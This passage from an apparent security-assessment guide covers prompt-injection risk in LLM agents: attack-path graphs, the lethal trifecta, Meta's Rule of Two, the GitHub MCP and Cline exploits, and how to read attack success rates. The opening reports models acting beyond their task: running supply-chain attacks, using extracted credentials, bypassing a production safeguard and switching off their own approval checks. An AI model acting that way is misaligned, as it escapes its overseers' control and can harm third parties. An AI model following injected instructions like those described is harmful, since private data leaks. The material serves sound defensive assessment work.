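Lemkin's agent may have made a mistake. A model may also take deliberate-looking steps that nobody requested to complete its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this behavior in September 2026 in a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with its cyber classifiers switched off, the model completed supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

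AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. But in an earlier set of cyber tests, outside a simulation, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, some directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI stopped the tests and declared a security incident.

These rates come from cyber tests, where attacking something is often part of the assignment, so they should not be applied to an office assistant. An agent that sorts email has much less reason to attack anyone. Results from ordinary work are more encouraging. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's tests put the two models in the opposite order, so a claim that one model behaves better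 than another is of little use without the test conditions.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's comparison is based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks. A company running 2,000 similar tasks a day would expect slightly more than one flag a day, so a low rate can still matter to a heavy user.

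The flagged cases are more informative than the rate. In one, the agent extracted a service's credential and used it to read workplace messages on Slack. In another, it changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. In a third, it enabled every action, turned off approval for each one, and then scheduled an automated job. Human approval would not have prevented the third case, because the agent could change the setting that required it.

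An assessor who considers only outside attackers would miss all of this. Filtering hostile input is worthwhile because it makes some attacks harder, but it can't stop a harmful action that no hostile input caused. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. OWASP gives this advice for prompt injection, but the same limits also reduce the harm a model can do by making a mistake or exceeding its task.

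The assessor can add the model to the deployment inventory's list of likely attackers without deciding whether it has motives. The entry should cover every credential the model could find, as well as those the team meant it to use. An agent with a shell may be able to reach passwords in configuration files and the settings that control its own permissions. If the agent can change a limit, the assessor should rate its actions as though that limit did not exist.

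## Connecting untrusted input to harmful actions

Once the assessor has listed the untrusted inputs and rated the actions, the next task is to work out which inputs can influence which actions. An attack requires a connection between the two. A stranger's email does no harm until a person or program acts on it, and an outsider can't misuse the function that sends mail without some way to influence it.

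### The system as a directed graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. The data-flow diagram becomes one if every arrow means "can influence". The nodes are the people who write content, the sources, the contexts, the actions and the assets. An attack path is then a chain of arrows from something an attacker controls to a specific harm:

attacker → source → context → action → asset

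The assessor starts at each source that an attacker can write to, follows the arrows, and lists every path that leads to an action affecting an asset. Action results return to the context, so a path can pass through the context more than once. To steal mail from the office assistant, an attacker's email would first have to trigger a search and then, with the results in the context, trigger a message.

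*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes two ways that influence spreads. It is explicit when parts of the attacker's text appear in the result, perhaps in altered form, as when an assistant copies a false bank account number from an email into a reply. It is implicit when the text affects what the model decides to do without appearing in the result, as when an email makes the assistant forward an unrelated contract. Searching outgoing mail for text from incoming mail would catch the account number but miss the contract.

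### Counting the pairs

Because the model reads its whole context as one sequence, an email about a parcel can affect which function it calls and with what arguments, even if the user asked about something else. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) calls this a lack of context-tool isolation. Unless software outside the model separates sources from actions, the assessor should draw an arrow from every source in a context to every action available in it.

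An arrow from an untrusted source to a harmful action disappears only if the application never loads the source into that context or never offers the action there. A filter that detects malicious text may lower an attack's likelihood, but the path should stay on the list. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

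The number of pairs to consider is therefore

pairs = untrusted sources × actions

The office assistant has four untrusted sources and five actions, which gives 20 source-action pairs. Displaying an answer counts as an action because the chat panel loads links and images. The developers could reduce the number of pairs by splitting the work between two contexts, as the table shows.

| Design | Untrusted sources | Actions | Pairs |
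|---|---|---|---|
| One context | Email, tracking results, indexed documents, pasted text | Search mail, look up a parcel, create a calendar entry, send mail, display an answer | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Split: delivery context | Email, tracking results | Search mail, look up a parcel, create a calendar entry | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Split: writing context | Indexed documents, pasted text | Send mail, display an answer | 2 × 2 = 4 |

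The split removes ten pairs, including the one from email to sending mail. Employees still need to know whether the supplier confirmed, so ordinary software displays a fixed message with the delivery date. However, the assistant can no longer draft a reply to an email by itself. An employee would have to paste the email into the writing context, which would put the sender's text there too.

Employees would probably complain about this, and a developer might respond by letting the delivery context pass a written summary to the writing context. Email and tracking results could then influence both actions in the writing context, which restores four pairs and brings the total to 14. If text can also pass in the other direction, all 20 pairs are possible again. A design that separates contexts therefore has to control what passes between them as well as what each one can do.

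### From pairs to a list of paths

A pair is only a candidate. According to *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which describes a tool for analyzing agents' code, an input may directly influence a sensitive operation, the program may transform data in a way that disconnects them, or validation and authorization checks may constrain the operation. The assessor can record the same distinctions by hand. Here are four of the 20 pairs in the original, single-context design:

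| Pair | Possible harm | Existing limit outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email → send mail | An outsider receives private messages | 30 messages an hour | Open |
| Tracking results → create a calendar entry | A false appointment, or an invitation that carries private text to an outside guest | None | Open |
| Indexed documents → look up a parcel | The tracking company receives private text | The function accepts only 12 digits | Constrained |
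| Pasted text → search mail | None until another action sends the results somewhere | Access to one mailbox | Part of a longer path |

Pairs alone are not enough for the last row because theft takes two actions, one to collect the data and another to send it out. The office assistant has four untrusted sources, one action that collects mail and up to four that could send it out, so there are up to 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 possible theft paths. Many share a step, and blocking that step blocks every path that uses it. A team can later arrange the paths for scoring in an attack-defense tree, which shows the attacker's steps and the defender's countermeasures to them.

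Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argues that an assessor must consider every possible combination of tools, because an agent may use any of them together. Five tools have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, counting the empty one, but 20 tools have more than a million, too many to review one at a time. In Invariant's method, toxic flow analysis, software builds a graph of the tools, labels each tool by how trusted its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, and then scores the dangerous sequences. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) called it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but listed it under "Assess". The results depend on the labels. If the software labels a document index as trusted because it is internal, the report will omit every path that starts there.

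Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for the three abilities needed to steal data: bringing in outside content, reading private data and sending data out. They found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) could contribute to such an attack. In their example, the attacker publishes a social media post. An assistant reads the post while answering an ordinary question, then opens a local file of access keys and emails the contents to the attacker. All three tools work as intended. The counts don't show how many people have installed a dangerous combination of tools.

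### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the same kind of theft. He warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

He interprets the last one broadly, to include even loading an image or offering a link. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated this sort of attack since 2023, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who mix tools from different suppliers have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

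Willison also writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three capabilities. That may no longer be true of some products. OpenAI reported in 2026 that attackers most often try to get ChatGPT to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product, however, and some attacks still succeed. The trifecta is still a good test of whether theft is possible, but a poor guide to how often it would happen.

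The trifecta also tests only for theft. Suppose an agent reads outside email and can delete documents but cannot contact anyone outside the company. The trifecta is incomplete, yet an email could still cause the agent to delete the documents. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that the trifecta leaves out "even nastier risks" from agents with tools. He thought a new rule from Meta solved this problem neatly.

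### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes its name from a policy for the Chromium browser project. Willison (2025) quotes that policy, which dates from 2019 and tells developers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

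- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single context should not act on its own. It needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which has the same problem as the office assistant. With [A] removed, Email-Bot processes email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This protection is incomplete because a friend can forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. With [B] removed, it works in an environment with no sensitive data, which is of little use for managing a real mailbox. With [C] removed, it writes only to trusted recipients or waits for a person to check each draft. Removing [C] is probably the most practical option for the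 office assistant, provided the team applies the same limits to calendar invitations and remote images.

Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. It could browse the web with no access to internal systems, then gain that access once it can no longer communicate externally. The untrusted pages are still in its context, so this restriction must last for the rest of the session. It must also prevent the agent from changing anything important internally, because [C] covers changes of state as well as communication. An agent that could no longer contact the web but could still edit customer records would have all three properties.

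The table tests both rules on five imaginary systems.

| System | Complete trifecta? | Rule of Two | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside email, searches the mailbox, sends mail to anyone | Yes | ABC, needs supervision | Theft of mail |
| Reads outside email, deletes company documents, can't contact outsiders | No | ABC, needs supervision | Loss of documents |
| Compares outside invoices with payment records and displays plain text | No | AB, allowed | An employee pays the wrong account |
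| Reads only trusted company code and changes a live database | No | BC, allowed | Accidental deletion |
| Browses the web and fills in forms, with no company data | No | AC, allowed | Spam sent in the company's name |

The Rule of Two covers the document deletion that the trifecta misses. But the last three systems comply with it and can still do harm. Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database without any untrusted input, and a false answer about an invoice can cost money even if the model only displays text. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes, spam or "lower consequence" results of prompt injection such as misinformation. "Lower consequence" is too mild a description when someone is about to make a payment based on the answer.

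Meta's original diagram labeled each combination of two properties "safe". Willison, who had initially praised the rule, objected to that label for [A] and [C], because untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can cause harm without any private data. One of the people who wrote the rule accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The same person explained that the rule was meant as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection and was never sufficient security, and that [B] includes any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data, so an agent without [B] can act freely only where nothing important is at stake.

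This reply answers much of Willison's objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Before a team can count the properties, it has to decide which systems are sensitive, which requires the list of actions and the harm each could do. A busy team could easily decide that a public web form isn't sensitive, and its agent could then submit 5,000 complaints through it. Both rules are most useful as a quick check on a finished list of paths. If an agent has all three properties and the list contains no serious path, the assessor has probably missed something.

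### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which a single plugin supplied every capability in the trifecta. Developers use the GitHub website to store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue, and a pull request proposes a change to the code. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent do all of this on a user's behalf. The server uses the user's account, so the agent can also reach the user's private repositories, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

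The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple game and several private ones. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, and put instructions in a public issue. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The table shows the attack path and the points where someone could have blocked it.

| Step | Where to cut the path | Cost or weakness |
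|---|---|---|
| An attacker opens an issue in the public repository | Have the agent read only issues from known contributors | The agent ignores bug reports from everyone else |
| The agent reads the issue at the user's request | Read public issues in a context with no private access | Work that needs both kinds of repository becomes slower |
| The agent reads the private repositories | Give the agent a credential for the public repository only | The user has to manage several credentials |
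| The agent opens a public pull request containing private data | Give it read-only access, or require approval before it publishes | A person has to notice the private data |
| The attacker reads the pull request | Delete it quickly | Someone may already have copied it |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The attack didn't require a flaw in the server's code. The researchers conclude that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone, because the weakness is in how the agent combines legitimate functions.

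Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, so the user could have stopped the attack at several points. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user might approve the read of private data, which could look like a reasonable step in understanding the issue. The pull request is a better place for a check because the user can see what is about to become public.

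Limiting the credential is more reliable because it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions and nobody is watching. A commenter in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion of the attack, pointed out that GitHub already offered access tokens limited to a single repository. Invariant considers such tokens too rigid for some work and recommends a rule, enforced by its own product, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but the published version checks only GitHub calls. If the same agent could also read files on the user's computer, instructions in a public issue could lead it to copy a local file into a pull request without accessing another repository.

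In the demonstration, this path worked with a model that Invariant described at the time as highly aligned. The demonstration doesn't include a success rate, and current models may refuse more often. The path itself doesn't depend on the model, so a newer model would justify lowering the estimated likelihood but not removing the entry from the list.

### Paths across sessions and agents

A one-repository rule also works only if sessions are separate. Suppose the agent's memory is shared across sessions. In one session, it reads a malicious issue and saves an instruction from it. In the next, it works on a private repository, recalls the instruction and saves some private details. In a third, it works on the public repository and includes those details in a pull request. Each session complies with the rule, but together they recreate the original path.

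The Rule of Two has the same problem because it counts properties within a session. Starting a fresh context removes untrusted text only if nothing reloads it. *Ghost in the Agent* therefore lists memory retrieval as a source, alongside web search and email. An assessor should assign [A] to any session that loads memories from an earlier session that had untrusted input, and draw the memory as a node with arrows in both directions.

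One agent can also influence another directly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a phone with one agent for text messages and another for settings. When the user asks the message agent to read a new text, it sends a request to the settings agent, which tries to uninstall an app. Reviewing each agent separately could miss this path, because the message agent has no function that can remove anything and the settings agent might appear to take no outside input. The paper's framework records links between agents as they occur but keeps a separate graph for each round of execution, so someone would have to join two graphs to trace a path that continued through stored memory.

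Some links don't involve a language model at all. Cline, an open-source coding agent, added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort the issues that people opened on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could open an issue and so influence the agent, which could run commands. Willison (2026) explains that this agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which should have limited the damage. But it shared a cache, a store of downloaded software components, with the job that built and published the nightly release. The full path was

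issue → sorting agent → command → shared cache → release job → publishing credentials → Cline's users

*Clinejection*, security researcher Khan's report on the flaw, says this allowed anyone with a GitHub account to compromise Cline's production releases between December 21, 2025, and February 9, 2026. On February 17, someone used a valid token to publish an unauthorized version that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that version was available for about eight hours and that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says only that the attacker "reportedly" used the path Khan described. That path is the most likely explanation. If it is correct, the token still worked eight days after the exposure ended, so closing a path doesn't stop an attacker from using credentials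 already stolen through it.

A team that left the cache out of its assessment of Cline's sorting agent would have found a weakness with limited consequences. It might even have given the agent more freedom, because the important credentials would have seemed out of reach. A forgotten link is dangerous because it looks the same as one that someone has checked for and ruled out. Forgetting one link can also hide several paths. In the split version of the office assistant, leaving the written summary off the diagram would hide four pairs, including the one from email to sending mail.

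For each pair of contexts or programs that a diagram shows as separate, the assessor should list what both can reach, including memory, caches, shared folders, document indexes, logs, credentials and any employee who copies text between them. Schwarz warns that cached content can re-enter processing without anyone evaluating it again, so a shared store needs an arrow even if the data was checked when it first arrived. Where the diagram has no arrow, the assessor should record what prevents the connection, who tested it and when.

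Testers can check a separation by putting a unique, harmless phrase in each untrusted source and later searching for it in the recorded contexts and shared stores. Finding the phrase in the wrong place shows that a link exists. A link may still exist if the search finds nothing, because a model can leave the phrase out of a summary, and implicit influence would carry none of the original text.

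## Estimating how often an attack would succeed

A list of attack paths shows what could go wrong but not how often. Most published evidence on frequency consists of attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in a stated test that achieved the attacker's goal. Anthropic and OpenAI both report these rates for their new models. The probability of a breach is a different quantity and can be far from the published rate, so copying the rate into an assessment as that probability could be misleading.

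### What an attack success rate measures

Take the path in which an outsider's email makes the office assistant send private messages to a stranger. The probability that this happens in a given year is roughly

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(read | attempt) × P(followed | read) × P(harm | followed)

where the vertical bar means "given". Someone has to send such an email, the application has to retrieve it, the model has to follow it, and the message has to get past any later limit. A typical test measures only the third factor, because the testers always attack and put their text where the model will read it. The first factor depends on who wants the company's mail and what easier ways they have of getting it. OWASP's low count of prompt injection incidents can't supply that factor either, since it mixes all four with under-reporting.

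Even the third factor depends on how testers count attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition that produced 8,648 successful attacks. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing how the model responded, submitted only 67,634 of them for judging. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

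The definition of success matters as much. In most of that competition's scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also met the conditions on the answer. A company that would lose just as much from an obvious attack as from a hidden one should use the higher figure.

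Safeguards outside the model can lower the success rate without any change to the model. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and counted only the attacks that the model encountered, so the rates exclude runs in which the agent never opened the malicious page.

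### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each email independently has a p = 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends n = 100 emails has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

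Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the next. The published results show that attacks on LLM applications rarely meet this condition. Several of these results come from Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions and turns the successful attacks into benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives one model's results at three different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

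| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, the same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

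The formula overestimates the success rate every time, probably because a single-attempt rate averages over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose an attack always works in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never works in the others. The average success rate is then 5%, whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times in each scenario. That average offers little reassurance to a company with one deployment, which may not know whether its deployment is one of the five.

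Reuse causes the opposite error, because an attacker who finds a message that works can send it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Only 0.5% of the original attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded, so having a working message makes an attacker's next try roughly a hundred times more likely to succeed. The message may also work in other scenarios and on other models. With minimal changes, one template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

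An attacker can test messages where the target company won't see them. They could buy their own subscription to the product, try a hundred messages on their own mailbox, and send only the one that works to the company's 400 employees. The company's logs would show one email per employee. The n in the formula should therefore include practice attempts, which the company can't prevent by limiting how many emails one sender can deliver.

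Reuse also changes how the damage is distributed. If 400 emails each had an independent 1% chance of success, the company could expect about four successes, and the chance of at least one would be 98%. If instead the same message went to all 400 employees and had a 1% chance of working on everyone and a 99% chance of working on no one, the average would still be four, but the chance of any success would be only 1%. An assessment that records only the average would be the same in both cases.

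### Results in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The 2026 cards show a clear improvement in resistance to prompt injection, at least against the tested attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. According to a passage that Schneier on Security quotes, the lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

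OpenAI has since reported a large improvement too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the product's safeguards switched on, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time on 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate is seven points higher than in Anthropic's card for the same number of attempts. OpenAI drew its attacks from Gray Swan competitions in the first two quarters of 2026, and a different selection of attacks probably explains much of the gap. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% should not be compared directly when choosing a supplier.

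In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. These tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist attacks. A model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained against, so the outside benchmark is better evidence of how often other attackers would succeed.

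Rates also differ widely with the kind of work the agent does and the tools it uses. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. With a graphical interface, the same model had the higher rates in the table above, and safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. A later VentureBeat report says that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Success rates in the browser without safeguards were far higher.

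The coding figures look worse for version 4.8 of Anthropic's model than for version 4.6, more likely because the tests differed than because the model became less secure. A success rate is almost meaningless without the setting, number of attempts and safeguards used in the test. None of the settings tested here exactly matches the office assistant's, but the tests of agents with business tools are probably the closest.

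An attack's chance of success also depends on its route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly through chat and higher rates against those that came through tools and outside content. Resisting prompt injection is also different from refusing a user's harmful request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's in every prompt injection test it includes. But in tests of the model as an agent, without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. These results are more reassuring for a company worried about malicious incoming email than for one worried about its own users.

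These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed seven weeks later. The assessor needs the results for the exact model the application calls, which may be older or newer than the one getting the most news coverage.

### Public red-teaming competitions

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a company could hire and measure what people can do when they keep changing their approach.

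*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the overall success rate in the paper's results table is 12.7%. The gap is almost the same size as in the 2026 competition, so the table may count only the attempts that participants submitted for judging.

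Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time in 2025, and direct attacks 5.7%. For attacks meant to trigger a prohibited action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%, respectively. Teams that test their own application by typing attacks into the chat box are therefore testing the route that worked less often. When the organizers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models broke nearly all the tested rules within ten queries.

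In Dziemian and colleagues' competition on indirect injection, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scenarios in which agents used business tools had the highest average rate (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). The order differed for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its rate for tools.

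About 0.5% of attack attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The share of scenarios, more than a third, may be more relevant to a company that runs the same task every day.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action to trigger. A stranger writing to the office assistant would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

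An upper limit for the average participant may still be too low for an expert. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and each of the four most widely applicable templates came from one person. Participants had only one turn per attack and could not adjust their text while the agent worked. The models are now old, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The differences between settings and between attackers will probably hold for longer than the percentages.

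### The AIRQ review

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) has a much more alarming figure in its full headline, which claims that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document. The article is about the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents in the second quarter of 2026 on their attack surface (how many ways an attacker can reach them), blast radius (how much damage they could do) and defenses.

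The 11% is the share of agents classed as "Fortified Leaders", which have a large attack surface and strong defenses. The article's description of the method doesn't mention sending agents malicious documents to see whether they resisted the attack. The other 89% aren't necessarily easy to attack, since an agent with few outside inputs would presumably fall into another category even if it were very safe.

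Tech Times' account doesn't make clear who published the review or how they arrived at the scores, and an assessor would need to know both before relying on it. The three dimensions are sensible and roughly match the inventories of inputs, actions and controls that a team should already have. But an assessor shouldn't use the 11% to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

### Duplicate findings

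Red-team reports often give the number of successful attacks, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a larger number means a more thorough test. The study compared two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn by trial and error to write injections. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers then used each tool's successful attacks to train a copy of the model to resist, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

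| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate while collecting attacks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, under the worst of the three attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defense. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that 40 tasks is a small test and that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked. A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

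He and colleagues think repetition is part of the explanation. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by using the trick again. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. According to Zorz, the developers of RL-Hammer reported that it could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

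The experiment was about training, but the same point applies to counting successful attacks. Three hundred emails that use one trick to reach one action are a single finding with three hundred examples. A tester should group successes by how they override the user's request and which attack path they follow, then report the number of groups and how many tasks each affects. Removing exact copies isn't enough. Dziemian and colleagues did that, and their successful attacks still included a cluster of 63 with almost the same text.

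Repetition distorts success rates in both directions. A tester who finds an attack that works and keeps repeating it will report a high rate for what may be one easily repaired weakness. A tester who tries a thousand versions of an attack that doesn't work will report a rate near zero, even though the application may have several weaknesses that nobody tested.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

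A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defense, watches what happens and rewrites the attack. Adaptive attackers generally succeed far more often, so a good score on a fixed test can be very misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that this is true of defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues cite evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%.

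PIPETTE, the training method that He and colleagues propose, rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies and not just new wording. Its results show the same gap. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. The second test used only the 40 tasks with known weaknesses, which exaggerates the difference, but a company should expect a serious attacker to look for weak tasks too.

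The result of testing with a fixed set of attacks also depends on where the attacks came from. In Dziemian and colleagues' comparison, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked against Opus 4.5. If a team tries a set of published attacks and none succeeds, the reason may be only that the attacks came from an easier target.

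Fixed tests are still worth running because they take little effort and are repeatable. They are best at catching regressions, such as a change to the system prompt that reopens an old weakness. The attack success rate they measure is the low end of an estimate rather than the middle.

### Choosing a range

The assessor should end up with a range for each attack path and a written statement of the conditions behind it. For the theft of mail through the office assistant, the work could go as follows:

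1. Define success as an event that software can detect. The testers put an invented price list in a test mailbox, and an attack succeeds if any of its contents reach an outside address by any route, including calendar invitations and image requests.

2. Test the deployment itself, with the same model version, system prompt, functions, memory and safeguards that employees use. The testers send real emails and then ask ordinary questions, so the result includes the chance that the application retrieves the email and the chance that a later limit stops the theft. A separate run with the email placed directly in the context shows how much of the protection comes from the model.

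3. Decide what the attacker can do. The record should state how many attempts the testers had, how much they knew about the application, and whether they could practice on a copy. At least some of them should adapt their attacks, for as long as a motivated outsider plausibly would.

4. Group the successes by strategy and path before calculating anything.

5. Give an interval instead of a single percentage. Three successes in 300 independent trials is a rate of 1%, but true rates from about 0.2% to 2.9% are reasonably consistent with that result.

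If no attack succeeded, the estimate should not be zero. Suppose the true success rate is p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p that would make such a run happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an attack never succeeds in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes.

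A published result of zero successful attacks also needs an upper bound. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks a company cares about, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 2.3%. The scenarios weren't chosen to represent any particular company, and later attackers may have better techniques, so the evidence supports no more than the "may have solved" in the title.

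This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 emails were ten versions each of 30 strategies, and the versions of a strategy tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound would be about 10%. Even that bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, so results from adaptive testers should normally set the top of the range.

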